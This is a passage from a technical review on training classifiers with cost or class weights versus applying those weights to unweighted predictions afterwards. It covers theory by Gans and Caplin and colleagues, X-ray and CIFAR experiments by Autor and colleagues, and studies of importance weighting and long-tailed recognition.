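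### Two accounts of what limits learning

The reason a model does not learn everything determines whether weighted training loses valuable distinctions, harmless ones or none. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) compared two accounts of why learning is incomplete. In the first, feasibility-based learning, a given architecture and data set allow a fixed set of models, and training finds the one with the lowest loss. They liken this to a factory that moves along a fixed production frontier when prices change. On this account, the information in an unweighted model is also available to weighted training, so weighted training can never do worse on the weighted loss than a rescaled unweighted model, and internal alignment would always hold.

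In the second account, cost-based learning, training behaves as if it minimised the loss plus a cost that depends on how much the model learns. Training may therefore fail to reach a model with a lower loss because its cost is too high, and changing the loss changes how much cost is worth accepting. Caplin and colleagues call these pseudo-costs because they need not correspond to computing time or money. They could arise from code that uses the loss to decide when to stop training or how to set other controls.

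They tested both accounts with networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, giving pneumonia 70, 90 or 99 percent of the total weight in training. For each loss, they compared the model trained on it with the other two models, whose outputs they rescaled. When measured with 99 percent of the weight on pneumonia, the model trained at that weight had a loss of 0.01370, and the one trained at 70 percent had a lower loss of 0.01365. They rejected the account that assumes a fixed set of models (p = 0.0014), although the gap is less than half a percent of the loss.

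Cost-based learning makes a weaker prediction. A model may beat another on the loss the other was trained on, but reassigning models among the losses must not lower the total loss. For the 70 and 99 percent weights, the two losses sum to 0.05120 when each model is scored on its own training loss and to 0.05127 when the models are swapped, which fits the prediction. The full set of three models also passed. Caplin and colleagues stress that the test had power, since any other assignment of models to losses would have failed it. However, only 53 percent of the samples they redrew from their data passed, so the result is compatible with cost-based learning but not strong evidence for it. Caplin, Martin and Marx later published a version of this work as *Modeling machine learning* (2025) in the *Journal of Economic Theory*.

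### Gans's contraction and separation theorems

Gans adopts the cost-based account and asks what it implies for any designer, whatever her costs. In his main model the outcome has two values. He describes a trained model by its distribution of posteriors, Q, whose average must equal the base rate. Training with a given loss produces the distribution that minimises:

E[H(Q)] + C(Q)

H is the residual loss, which Gans calls the Bayes risk. C is a cost of learning that represents limited data, limited capacity, early stopping and regularisation (penalties on complex models). If C were zero, training on a strictly proper loss would give the model full information.

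He calls one distribution of posteriors more informative than another with the same average if it is more spread out, meaning that every convex function has at least as high an expected value under it. The less informative distribution is then a mean-preserving contraction of the other, with posteriors closer to the base rate.

The argument depends on two further assumptions. The first, diminishing value of information, is that putting preferences into the loss lowers the value of information, and lowers it by more for more informative posteriors. With two outcomes, this means that the weighted residual loss minus the unweighted one is a convex function of q, so the weighted loss is less curved at every probability. The second, comparability, is that one of the two kinds of training produces a more informative distribution than the other.

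Theorem 1 states that weighted training then yields a mean-preserving contraction of the posteriors from unweighted training. To prove it, Gans adds two inequalities, which state that each distribution of posteriors is best for its own loss once learning costs are included. The learning costs cancel, leaving the condition that Caplin and colleagues checked with their swaps, that the total loss is no higher when each model is scored on its own loss than when the losses are swapped. If the weighted model had the more spread-out posteriors, the convexity of the difference between the losses would contradict this condition. By comparability, the unweighted model must therefore be at least as informative.

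Theorem 2, the separation theorem, follows in one step because more spread-out posteriors cannot lower the expected utility of the best action. Unweighted training followed by the right decision rule therefore does at least as well as weighted training for every decision problem, including the one whose costs were used to set the weights.

Gans illustrates the mechanism with an example solved exactly. The residual loss is q − (1 − t)q², where t measures how far preferences have entered the loss, and the learning cost rises with the square of the posteriors' variance. With a base rate of 20 percent and a cost parameter of 10 (numbers invented here for illustration), training at t = 0 can give 29 percent of patients a probability of 70 percent and the rest a probability of zero. At t = 0.5, it gives 44 percent of patients a probability of 45 percent and the rest zero. At t = 1, everyone stays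 at 20 percent. A designer with a threshold of 50 percent would act on some patients under the first model and none under the other two, and adjusting the threshold could not restore the lost information.

The theorem assumes that whoever uses the predictions can apply the best decision rule without effort. Gans shows that weighting can work better when users have limited attention, and he also considers where to put preferences in language models. He notes that a doctor may combine the model's output with something else she knows, such as the patient's age. Predictions that are more informative across all patients then guarantee better decisions only if they are also more informative within each age group.

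### The scale of the weights

The diminishing-value assumption is easy to check for class-weighted log loss. Gans's Proposition 1 shows that it holds, relative to unweighted log loss, only if neither weight exceeds 1. He also gives the curvature of the weighted residual loss as a multiple of the unweighted curvature:

ρ(q) = w₀w₁ / [(1 − q)w₀ + qw₁]

where w₁ is the weight on pneumonia and w₀ the weight on its absence. A value below 1 means that the weighted loss gives a smaller reward for separating patients around probability q.

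Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves the best outputs unchanged, but it multiplies ρ by that number. The figures below are calculated from Gans's formula and appear in neither paper. In all three rows, the weights have a ratio of 99 to 1.

| Weights on absence and presence | ρ at 0.1% | ρ at 1% | ρ at 10% | ρ at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
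| 0.02 and 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 and 19.8 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 1.83 | 0.40 |

In the middle row, ρ equals 0.0396/(0.02 + 1.96q). It is above 1 when q is below 1 percent and falls to 0.04 when q is 50 percent. It equals 1 at the hospital's own threshold, as it does at the implied threshold for any two weights that add up to 2. Because ρ is above 1 at low probabilities, Gans's condition fails for these weights and his theorem does not apply to them. The theory therefore does not imply that weighting always weakens learning. This does not show that weighted training would do better, since the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

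The first row satisfies the condition, but partly for a reason unrelated to asymmetric costs. Halving every penalty in an ordinary log loss would also reduce learning in this model, because the benefit of learning would halve while its cost stayed the same. Gans acknowledges that the scale has to be fixed for the comparison to be meaningful. With weights above 1, he says, the condition "must be checked rather than taken for granted", and weighting can in principle make a model more informative.

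Autor and colleagues scale the weights differently in their theory and their experiments. Their diagram for two classes compares weights of 0.99 and 0.01 with equal weights of 0.5, which is the same comparison as the middle row. In their experiments, they scale the weights so that a model that outputs only the base rates has the same average loss with and without weights. Pneumonia made up 0.3 percent of their X-ray training data. Given that share and the shares they report for three other diseases, this rule must have put a weight of about 20 or more on pneumonia and at least 0.2 on every other class.

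The bottom row of the table is therefore a cautious guide to the X-ray models. At a probability of 1 percent, their weighted loss gave at least ten times the unweighted reward for separating pneumonia from everything else, and the reward stayed higher up to about 20 percent. The weights reduced the reward for telling the other classes apart, such as a collapsed lung from a healthy one, because each of those classes had a weight below 1. If flattening explains poor results in these models, it must do so mainly by limiting what the network learns about the other 99.7 percent of images.

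How much the loss's scale matters also depends on the training method. For the X-rays, Autor and colleagues used Adam, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients (the slopes that training follows), so multiplying the whole loss by a constant barely changes the steps. Rescaling also leaves the relative rewards for distinctions at different probabilities unchanged. Compared with unweighted log loss, 99-to-1 weights raise the reward for distinctions around 0.1 percent by a factor of about 45 relative to those around 50 percent. This shifts the reward towards the low probabilities at which this hospital makes its decisions.

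### When the loss changes which distinctions the model learns

Comparability requires one model to be more informative than the other, so the choice of loss can only change how much a model learns. This excludes the best case for weighted training, where weighting the loss leads the model to learn one distinction in place of another, as the engineer may intend.

In an invented example, three groups of equal size have pneumonia rates of 0.2, 3 and 15 percent, and the model can give only two different outputs. Unweighted log loss is lowest if the model gives the first two groups the same output, because the patients at 15 percent stand out most. The hospital then treats everyone, at an average cost of 0.939. With 99-to-1 weights, the loss is lowest if the model gives the last two groups the same output. The hospital then sends the first group home and treats the others, and the average cost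 falls to 0.673.

Neither model is more informative than the other, so Gans's theorems do not cover this case. The weighted loss's advantage also depends on the groups' rates. If the third group had a rate of 20 percent, the weighted loss would narrowly favour the worse merger, as the unweighted loss does. The example also assumes a fixed set of attainable models. Caplin and colleagues rejected that account for their X-ray networks, though the difference they found was small.

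Gans calls comparability a "substantive restriction", though he considers it natural when a single control, such as the amount of data or the length of training, determines how much a model learns. Without comparability, his proof still shows that if the diminishing-value condition holds, the weighted model can't be strictly more informative than the unweighted one. In an appendix, he extends both theorems to more than two classes, but warns that comparability is a much stronger assumption there because two distributions over many classes often can't be ranked.

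His theory does offer a way to detect such cases. After calibrating both models, an engineer can compute the average amount by which each model's predicted probabilities exceed a cut-off k, counting the excess as zero for predictions below k. Plotting this average against k gives a curve for each model. If weighted training only contracts the posteriors, the unweighted model's curve is never below the weighted model's. In the example with three groups, the curves cross. At a cut-off of 1 percent, the averages are 5.1 percentage points for the unweighted model and 5.3 for the weighted one, while at 10 percent they are 1.7 and zero. Gans says that systematic crossings would show that contraction is the wrong description. Autor and colleagues report average losses and utilities, which are not enough to determine whether the curves cross.

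### The choice among unweighted losses

A designer who follows the separation theorem still has to choose a strictly proper loss, and Gans applies the same reasoning to that choice. If one loss is more curved than another at every probability, it gives a larger reward for every distinction the model draws, and under the same assumptions it produces posteriors that are at least as informative.

Log loss does better than the Brier score by this standard. The curvature of log loss's residual loss has a size of 1/[q(1 − q)], which is 4 at a probability q of 50 percent and 101 at 1 percent, while the Brier score's is 2 everywhere. The difference is largest for rare outcomes, where a hospital with a threshold of 1 percent needs the most precision.

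The ranking depends on scale, as it did for the weights. Some engineers compute the Brier score by adding the squared errors for both classes, which doubles the score and raises its curvature to 4. Log loss still curves at least as much at every probability. Scaling the Brier score up any further makes it curve more than log loss around 50 percent and less at the extremes, so the theory no longer ranks the two. Gans therefore presents the result as guidance for choosing among losses on a fixed scale. The result does not establish that log loss will give better decisions in a particular network.

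### Training, data and outputs outside the model

Neither theory describes gradient descent. Gans says he does not assume that any particular training algorithm solves his minimisation problem. His learning cost depends only on how spread out the posteriors are, so two distinctions that spread them equally have the same learning cost, even if one depends on an obvious white patch in the lung and the other on a faint texture. A real network may learn the first far more easily, and its architecture affects which patterns it learns. Autor and colleagues likewise present their curves as an illustration of how weights distort the loss surface, not as a prediction of where training ends.

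Weights can disrupt training in a way that the curvature of the loss does not capture. Autor and colleagues trained their X-ray models on batches of 16 images. With pneumonia in 0.3 percent of images, about 95 percent of randomly drawn batches would contain no cases. In the others, one image would have 99 times the weight of each other image in the batch. The training steps would therefore be much more erratic than in unweighted training, even if both losses gave the same reward for every distinction. Either erratic steps or flattened incentives could explain a finding that weighted models perform worse.

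Finite data raises a related problem. Autor and colleagues interpret their probabilities as coming from an idealised, infinite data set in which some error is unavoidable. In a real training set, the model may give each image a different output, so the frequency of pneumonia at each output is either 0 or 1. A network that has memorised its few pneumonia images would then seem to have learned perfect posteriors. Gans uses his learning cost to represent a shortage of data, but the cost only limits how informative the posteriors are. It does not represent overfitting, where a model does well on the training images and badly on new ones, which heavy weights on a few cases could make more likely.

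Both theories also assume that the designer sees only the model's final probabilities. The numbers a network computes before its output may differ between two groups even if it gives both the same probability. A designer with access to those numbers could refit the network's last step to recover the distinction without retraining the rest. Autor and colleagues note that their framework could allow post-processing to use such internal representations, but leave that extension to future work.

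## Experiments with cost weights on chest X-rays and photographs

Engineers who want a network to avoid a particular error often penalise that error more heavily during training. Caplin and colleagues give the example of CheXNeXt, an influential network for detecting diseases on chest X-rays, whose loss penalised a missed pneumonia about a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm. Autor and colleagues use the term "aligned learning premise" for the belief behind this practice, which is that training on the human's objective improves results on that objective because it influences what the network learns.

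Experiments on chest X-rays and small photographs tested the premise. In both, training without the cost weights and applying them to the predictions afterwards gave a lower weighted loss on average than training with them. The weighted loss is smooth and convex in the predictions, so it has none of the flat stretches that make the hospital's decision-based loss hard to train on.

### The images and the networks

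The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest images with labels for up to 14 diseases. Software produced the labels, without a radiologist re-examining each image. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images that had exactly one label, counting "no finding" as a label, so every image belonged to one of 15 classes. They trained on 70 percent of the images and tested on 20 percent. The training program used the remaining 10 percent as validation data to determine when to take smaller steps.

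The network was a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image classifier pretrained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each run made 40 passes (epochs) through the training images, with a test after each pass.

Four experiments each gave one disease 99 times the weight of any other class. The diseases were pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and infiltration (an abnormal shadow in the lung tissue). A fifth experiment weighted each class in inverse proportion to its frequency, a common remedy for unbalanced data, so that all 15 classes had the same total weight.

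The photographs came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, benchmark collections with 10 and 100 equally common classes. The network used for the photographs was a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, which cuts an image into small patches and processes them with the kind of architecture that language models use. Autor and colleagues put the 99-to-1 weight on the hardest class in each collection, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100, because the network already recognised the other classes almost perfectly.

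This network had also been pretrained on ImageNet. The experiments therefore show how cost weights affect the last stage of training, in networks that can already detect many visual patterns. The effect might be different in a network trained from scratch.

The scaling rule keeps a base-rate network's average loss unchanged. It gives cats a weight of 9.2 and every other class 0.09 in CIFAR-10, and gives maple trees 50 and every other class 0.5 in CIFAR-100. Each condition had five weighted and five unweighted training runs.

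### Two inequalities

Let Pᵘ be the output of a network trained with the weights and P the output of one trained without them. The function pᵘ converts an unweighted output to suit the weights. Autor and colleagues conclude that weighted training has failed at internal alignment if

E[ℓᵘ(pᵘ(P), Y)] < E[ℓᵘ(Pᵘ, Y)]

and at external alignment if

E[u(δ(pᵘ(P)), Y)] > E[u(δ(Pᵘ), Y)]

The decision rule δ picks the class with the highest output. The utility u is the weight of the true class if the network picks that class, and zero otherwise. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 1 percent chance of pneumonia, 39 percent of infiltration and 60 percent of no finding. Multiplying the pneumonia probability by 99 makes it the highest value, so the system reports pneumonia.

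Each test compares only two methods, so it can reveal a failure but cannot establish alignment, even if the two methods tie. A third method, such as training with weights of 10 to 1 and then correcting the outputs, might still beat both.

### Results

The figures below are averages over five runs, each measured at the point where it did best on the test data. "Ex post" means unweighted training followed by the conversion.

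| Class with the heavy weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post | Reduction in loss | Utility, weighted training | Utility, ex post | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 0.292 | 0.309 | 5.82% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.00% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 0.355 | 0.363 | 2.25% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.597 | 0.597 | 0.00% |
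| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 0.125 | 0.130 | 4.00% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.10% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.94% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst ex post run had a lower weighted loss than the best run of weighted training, which is consistent evidence of internal failure. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this in a given row would be 1 in 252. For infiltration, the ranges overlapped, with losses of 0.210 to 0.213 for the ex post runs and 0.212 to 0.215 for weighted training.

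The evidence of external failure is weaker. Ex post weighting had the higher average utility in five rows and tied in two, but maple trees and the inverse-frequency weights were the only cases in which every ex post run beat every weighted run. For pneumonia, the worst ex post run and the best weighted run both had a utility of 0.296. For cardiomegaly, weighted training had higher utility than ex post weighting in its best run (0.337 against 0.336) and in its worst run (0.332 against 0.328).

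All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because they use each run's best point on the test data, whereas a hospital would have to choose when to stop training without seeing the test results. Picking the best point cannot explain why ex post weighting had the lower loss on pneumonia, because its loss was lower at every epoch of every run. The lowest losses also came within the first ten epochs, which Autor and colleagues take as evidence that longer training would not have let the weighted networks catch up. Picking the best point generally favors the method whose results fluctuate more, so if that is weighted training, the table understates its disadvantage.

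The rarity of a class does not explain the size of its reduction in loss. Infiltration and cats each make up about a tenth of the images in their training sets, yet infiltration had the smallest reduction and cats had the largest. Pneumothorax had a larger reduction than cardiomegaly, although it is twice as common in the training data, at 2.4 percent against 1.2 percent.

Six of the seven rows use the same 99-to-1 ratio. A bank or hospital that considers one error five times as bad as another would use much milder weights, and these experiments do not show whether such weights would do harm.

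### Gains in loss and gains in utility

Autor and colleagues expected smaller differences in utility than in loss, because a better probability raises utility only if it leads the network to pick a different class.

The percentages also depend on how much room for improvement remained. A CIFAR-10 network that knew only the base rates would have a loss of 2.303. Weighted training removed 98.6 percent of that loss and ex post weighting removed 99.0 percent, so the 27.3 percent reduction is relative to the very small loss that remained after weighted training. The highest possible utility in CIFAR-10 is 1 and weighted training had already reached 0.988, so no method could have raised it by much more than 1 percent. The maple tree result looks more substantial relative to the room that remained, because the increase from 0.960 to 0.969 closed more than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

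The utility gains are small, however, when converted into numbers of images. The CIFAR-100 test set has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show maple trees. Each correctly identified maple tree adds 0.005 to the average utility, so the whole gain on CIFAR-100 is equivalent to correctly identifying about two more maple trees, or about 180 more photographs of other things. The gain on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to correctly identifying about one more photograph of a cat.

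About 55 of the roughly 18,000 X-rays in the test set would show pneumonia, at a rate of 0.3 percent. The scaling rule implies a pneumonia weight of about 20 to 65, depending on how common the other diseases are. The utility gain of 0.017 is therefore equivalent to correctly identifying about 5 to 15 more of those 55 images. That would matter to the patients, but much of the gain could come from a few unusual X-rays.

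Autor and colleagues acknowledge that utility depends heavily on single images of a rare disease. They note that the epoch with the lowest weighted loss is not necessarily the one with the highest utility. They do not report confidence intervals or say whether they drew new test images for each run. If all five runs used the same test images, they would show that the result does not depend on luck in training, but not that it would hold for other patients.

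The test patients also differ from those a hospital would see. About 1.3 percent of the full collection, or some 1,400 images, has a pneumonia label. The experiment used only images with a single label, which left about 270 pneumonia images and excluded the roughly four in five that had at least one other finding.

### Predictions without the correction

For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the unweighted networks without converting their outputs. These raw predictions, which leave out the designer's costs, did worse than the weighted networks' predictions on both the weighted loss and utility. An engineer who removes the weights from training and forgets to apply them afterwards would therefore do better to keep them.

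Without the conversion, unweighted training does not outperform weighted training. Autor and colleagues cite this result against a possible explanation from classical statistics, that weights waste information. According to the Gauss–Markov theorem, an unweighted linear regression gives more precise estimates than a weighted one if the errors are uncorrelated and equally variable. If the same effect explained these experiments, unweighted training should do better even on the raw predictions.

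This objection is not conclusive. In a regression, the weighted and unweighted fits estimate the same coefficients, so neither needs converting. But the two losses used on the X-rays have different best outputs for the same patient. The regression result should therefore be compared with the X-ray results after conversion, where unweighted training does better. The control shows that unweighted outputs do not already suit the designer's costs. Weights might still reduce precision by making the network depend heavily on a few examples. With 99-to-1 weights, the roughly 190 pneumonia images among some 64,000 in the training set carried 23 percent of the total weight.

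### Earlier experiments with two classes

A weighted network can have a high loss because it has learned too little or because its outputs make poor use of what it has learned. Caplin and colleagues' 2022 test of their correction for class weights is relevant to the second cause. They trained networks to classify X-rays only by whether they showed pneumonia. For each weighting, they trained 400 networks on different splits of the data and averaged the outputs for each image.

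The averaged outputs were close to loss-calibrated even with 99 percent of the weight on pneumonia, so a large group of networks can evidently produce sensible outputs despite heavy weights. The evidence is a set of graphs with logarithmic axes, which make an error of 10 or 20 percent in a probability look small. The graphs also don't measure how much the networks learned.

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin and colleagues compared what the networks had learned, averaging 96 networks for each image. The table gives the full results, with the outputs converted to suit each loss used for scoring.

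| Weight on pneumonia in the scoring loss | Networks trained at 70% | Networks trained at 90% | Networks trained at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.03750 | 0.03752 | 0.03762 |
| 90% | 0.03349 | 0.03352 | 0.03362 |
| 99% | 0.01365 | 0.01366 | 0.01370 |

The networks with the mildest training weights did best on every loss, including the two that put more weight on pneumonia. The effect was in the same direction as in the later multi-class results, but smaller. Even on the 99 percent loss, training with the milder weight reduced the loss by less than 0.4 percent, compared with 7 percent for pneumonia in the 15-class experiment. Autor and colleagues describe the two-class effects as statistically significant but economically small. They infer that misalignment grows with the complexity of the prediction problem.

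The experiments differ in too many other ways to support that inference. The two-class networks had about five times as many pneumonia images as the 15-class networks. Their training stopped when the validation loss stopped improving, whereas the 15-class networks ran for 40 epochs and were scored on their best one. The mildest weighting in the two-class comparison was 70 percent, so the table includes no networks trained without weighting.

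Averaging is probably the most important difference between the two-class and 15-class experiments. For a convex loss such as log loss, the average of several networks' outputs never has a higher loss than the networks' average loss, and the reduction tends to grow as the networks disagree more. If heavy weights harm individual networks mainly by making their predictions erratic, averaging 96 of them would remove much of the harm. The two-class effects could then be small even if the number of classes made no difference. Scoring the two-class networks one at a time, or averaging the 15-class ones, would help show whether averaging is the reason.

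### Possible causes of the higher loss

Autor and colleagues attribute the failures to weaker incentives to learn under a weighted loss. Their experiments compare final losses and utilities, which other factors could also affect.

The training settings may have suited the unweighted loss better. Apart from the loss, the experiments followed standard procedures, and the paper does not report a separate search for settings that suit weighted training. A weighted loss might need smaller steps or larger batches. The vision transformer's training also capped the size of the gradient at each step, which shortens steps more often when a loss produces occasional large gradients.

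The X-ray program cut its learning rate tenfold whenever the validation loss stopped improving. The validation set would have contained only about 27 pneumonia images. If the program applied the 99-to-1 weights to that set, a few difficult images could have made a cut come too early or too late. The harm would then come from the training program, and a fixed learning-rate schedule might remove it.

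Rare cases can make training steps erratic on X-rays, but this is less likely to explain the result on photographs. A batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images contains about 51 cats on average, so a batch with no cats is extremely unlikely. However, the cats account for 92 percent of the weight in each step, which leaves the other 461 photographs with little influence. Less precise steps could therefore still contribute to the result.

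Poorly chosen outputs may also explain some of the weighted networks' excess loss. The internal test converts the unweighted networks' outputs but scores the weighted networks' outputs unchanged, so overconfidence would raise the weighted networks' loss even if they had learned just as much as the unweighted ones. An engineer could check this by estimating how often each disease occurs at each output, replacing the output with the best one for those frequencies and recomputing the loss. Autor and colleagues describe ways of making such estimates but do not report the result for these networks. The 2022 experiment offers limited reassurance because it tested averaged outputs rather than single networks.

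Comparing ROC curves would be a more direct measurement. An ROC curve shows, for every threshold, the share of sick patients a system detects and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. Converting the outputs of a two-class network changes the threshold but not the curve, because the patients stay in the same order. A lower curve for the weighted network would therefore indicate that it separates sick and healthy patients less well, whether or not its outputs are calibrated.

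Autor (2026), in *MIT 14.662 Spring 2026, Lecture 3*, explains the result by comparing it with research on radiologists, where differences in skill put doctors on different ROC curves and differences in preferences put them at different points on the same curve. He says that weighting the loss directs a network to the right point but can distort what it learns about the curve. The paper by Autor and colleagues reports no ROC curves for the networks, and the lecture repeats the pneumonia result without adding an experiment. In August 2026, the paper's MIT project page still listed the November 2025 version.

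## Experiments with reweighting in other models and fields

The X-ray and photograph experiments mostly gave one class a heavy weight to represent more serious errors. Other researchers more often add weights because a class is rare, and many score their models on measures that count rare and common classes equally. Such a measure is a utility that weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. As in the X-ray experiments, large image networks tend to do better on these measures when researchers correct for class imbalance after the network has learned its features, though small decision trees can do better with weights. Few of the studies compare a weighted loss directly with converted unweighted outputs, so their results depend on which alternative they tested.

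### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

A large network can usually learn to classify all of its training images correctly. It can then lower the log loss further by scaling up its scores, because this raises the probability it assigns to each correct label. The scores therefore keep growing as long as training continues.

This growth gradually cancels the effect of the weights. For an image that the network classifies correctly and confidently, log loss is close to e^(−m), where the margin m is the amount by which the right class's score exceeds the wrong one's. A weight of 99 changes the loss to 99e^(−m), which is about e^(−(m − 4.6)) because the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the weight has the same effect on the loss as reducing the margin by 4.6. This strongly affects where the network draws the boundary between classes if margins are around 5, but has almost no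 effect if they are around 500. For linear models on data they can separate, theorists had proved that training approaches the boundary farthest from the closest examples on either side. Weighting the examples doesn't change that boundary, because it depends only on where they lie.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave the same way. They trained image classifiers for 1,000 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. The class weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, with nine runs for each setting. Early in training, the networks assigned more test images to the class with the heavier weight. By the end, the share of images they labelled as dogs had no clear relationship with the weights.

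On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78 percent of runs that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison somewhat favours the weighted models because each was a majority vote of nine runs, which removes some random disagreement.

Elkan's rule that changing the mix of training examples is equivalent to changing their weights also failed in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. When they removed part of one class from the training data, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weights that should have offset the imbalance did not.

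L2 regularisation and batch normalisation, two common additions to training, each restored part of the weights' effect. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which stops the scores from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network, and Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why it helped. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the scores and made no difference. Byrd and Lipton objected that a designer who relies on L2 regularisation makes the influence of her weights depend on a setting unrelated to them.

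This failure differs from the one in the X-ray experiments. A network unaffected by the loss weights may have learned the right distinctions, but its decisions do not reflect how bad the designer considers each error. A hospital that trained such a network with 99-to-1 weights and kept a cut-off of 50 percent would in effect treat both errors as equally bad. Ex post weighting might not solve the problem, because a network with very large scores gives probabilities close to 0 or 1, and shifting the scores by 4.6 would change too few decisions. The hospital would first have to recalibrate the network on new data.

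The effect probably does not explain the X-ray results. Those networks reached their lowest losses within ten epochs, and the weights still mattered then, since the weighted networks did better on the pneumonia-weighted loss than the unweighted ones did before conversion. Byrd and Lipton also found that the weights' influence faded slowly. The predictions of the most heavily weighted versions of BERT, a language model, took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas engineers typically fine-tune it for three or four.

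Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the effect of the weights fades. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training stops after a limited number of steps, weights can still affect how well a network handles new data. They do this by changing the margins and balancing the training data against the data the network will receive in use.

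In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights of up to 128 to 1, 500 epochs and three runs per setting. By about epoch 230, every version labelled half of the test images as dogs, which was the correct share. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect when the training data contained equal numbers of cats and dogs.

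Vo removed images to create unbalanced training sets, with ratios of up to 16 to 1, then weighted the loss to compensate. The weights did not correct the networks' bias towards the larger class, with or without L2 regularisation. Vo suspects that the different sizes of the training sets may be responsible and calls for more experiments. The experiment used three runs and only one strength of L2 regularisation, so it does not rule out that a stronger penalty would work. On a simple artificial data set with two features, weights did correct a 10-to-1 imbalance, even in a small neural network.

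Vo also tested a shift within classes. He trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles and changed the proportions of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks. Accuracy on new images was about 50.3 percent with weights, without weights and in a control with no shift. Since even the control was barely better than guessing, the experiment gives no evidence about the effect of weights.

### Rare classes and the features a network learns

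In an image network, the backbone turns the pixels into a list of features, and the classifier, usually a single layer, turns the features into a score for each class. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested which of the two parts benefits from rebalancing.

Kang and colleagues' main data set, ImageNet-LT, has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. The test set has the same number of images from each class, so the objective is accuracy with every class counted equally. They rebalanced the training data by picking a class at random, then an image from that class. On average, this gives each class the same influence as weighting the loss by inverse class frequency.

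The table shows the accuracy of one network, ResNeXt-50, in percent. Frequent classes have more than 100 training images and rare classes have fewer than 20.

| Training method | Frequent classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling throughout | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Balanced sampling throughout | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Gradual change from natural to balanced sampling | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |
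| Natural sampling, then balanced retraining of the classifier only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

The classifier learns from balanced data whether the whole model is trained with balanced sampling or only the classifier is retrained with it. The two methods differ mainly in how the backbone learns its features. The model that learned its features with natural sampling was 4.4 points more accurate overall and 11.5 points more accurate on rare classes, though its classifier also had ten extra epochs of training, which may account for part of the gap. Kang and colleagues then tested each method of adjusting the classifier on features learned with different sampling schemes, and natural sampling gave the best overall accuracy.

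This supports Autor and colleagues' central claim and suggests that the harm from rebalanced training occurs in the backbone. *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) reports that a separate study also found that rebalancing the whole network harms its features, while natural sampling harms the classifier's performance on rare classes.

Kang and colleagues' closest equivalent to ex post weighting adjusts a trained classifier without further training. In a network trained on natural samples, the classifier's parameters tend to be larger for frequent classes, which biases its decisions towards them. Kang and colleagues reduced this bias by dividing each class's parameters by a power of their overall size. The adjusted network reached 49.4 percent accuracy, almost the same as retraining the classifier. The designer still has to choose the power, which Kang and colleagues did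 by cross-validation.

Training settings explain some of the harm from rebalancing. When Kang and colleagues retrained the backbone along with the classifier, accuracy was 46.3 percent. With a learning rate a tenth as large, it rose to 48.8 percent, close to the 49.5 percent they got when they retrained only the classifier. A search for better settings might also have narrowed the gap in the X-ray experiments.

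A specialised loss that sets wider margins for rare classes and adds weights only late in training also did better than Kang and colleagues' adjusted classifier in one comparison. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 8,142 species, its published accuracy was 68.0 percent, against 65.6 percent for the adjusted classifier, both after 90 epochs. Kang and colleagues could not reproduce the published figure, and their own method reached 69.3 percent after 200 epochs. Adding weights late, once the network has learned most of its features, may do less harm than applying them from the start.

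### Adjusting the scores or adjusting the loss

Menon and colleagues (2021) developed two versions of a correction for rare classes, one applied after training and one built into the loss. Both adjust the logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. As *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) describes it, the post-training version subtracts τ log π from each class's logit, where π is the class's share of the training data and τ sets the strength of the correction. When τ is 1, this is the same as dividing each probability by the class's share.

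Suppose a network gives a photograph a 60 percent chance of showing a common snake and a 3 percent chance of showing a rare one. The common species makes up 20 percent of the training images and the rare one 0.1 percent. Dividing each probability by the species' share of the training images gives 3 for the common snake and 30 for the rare one, so the system reports the rare snake.

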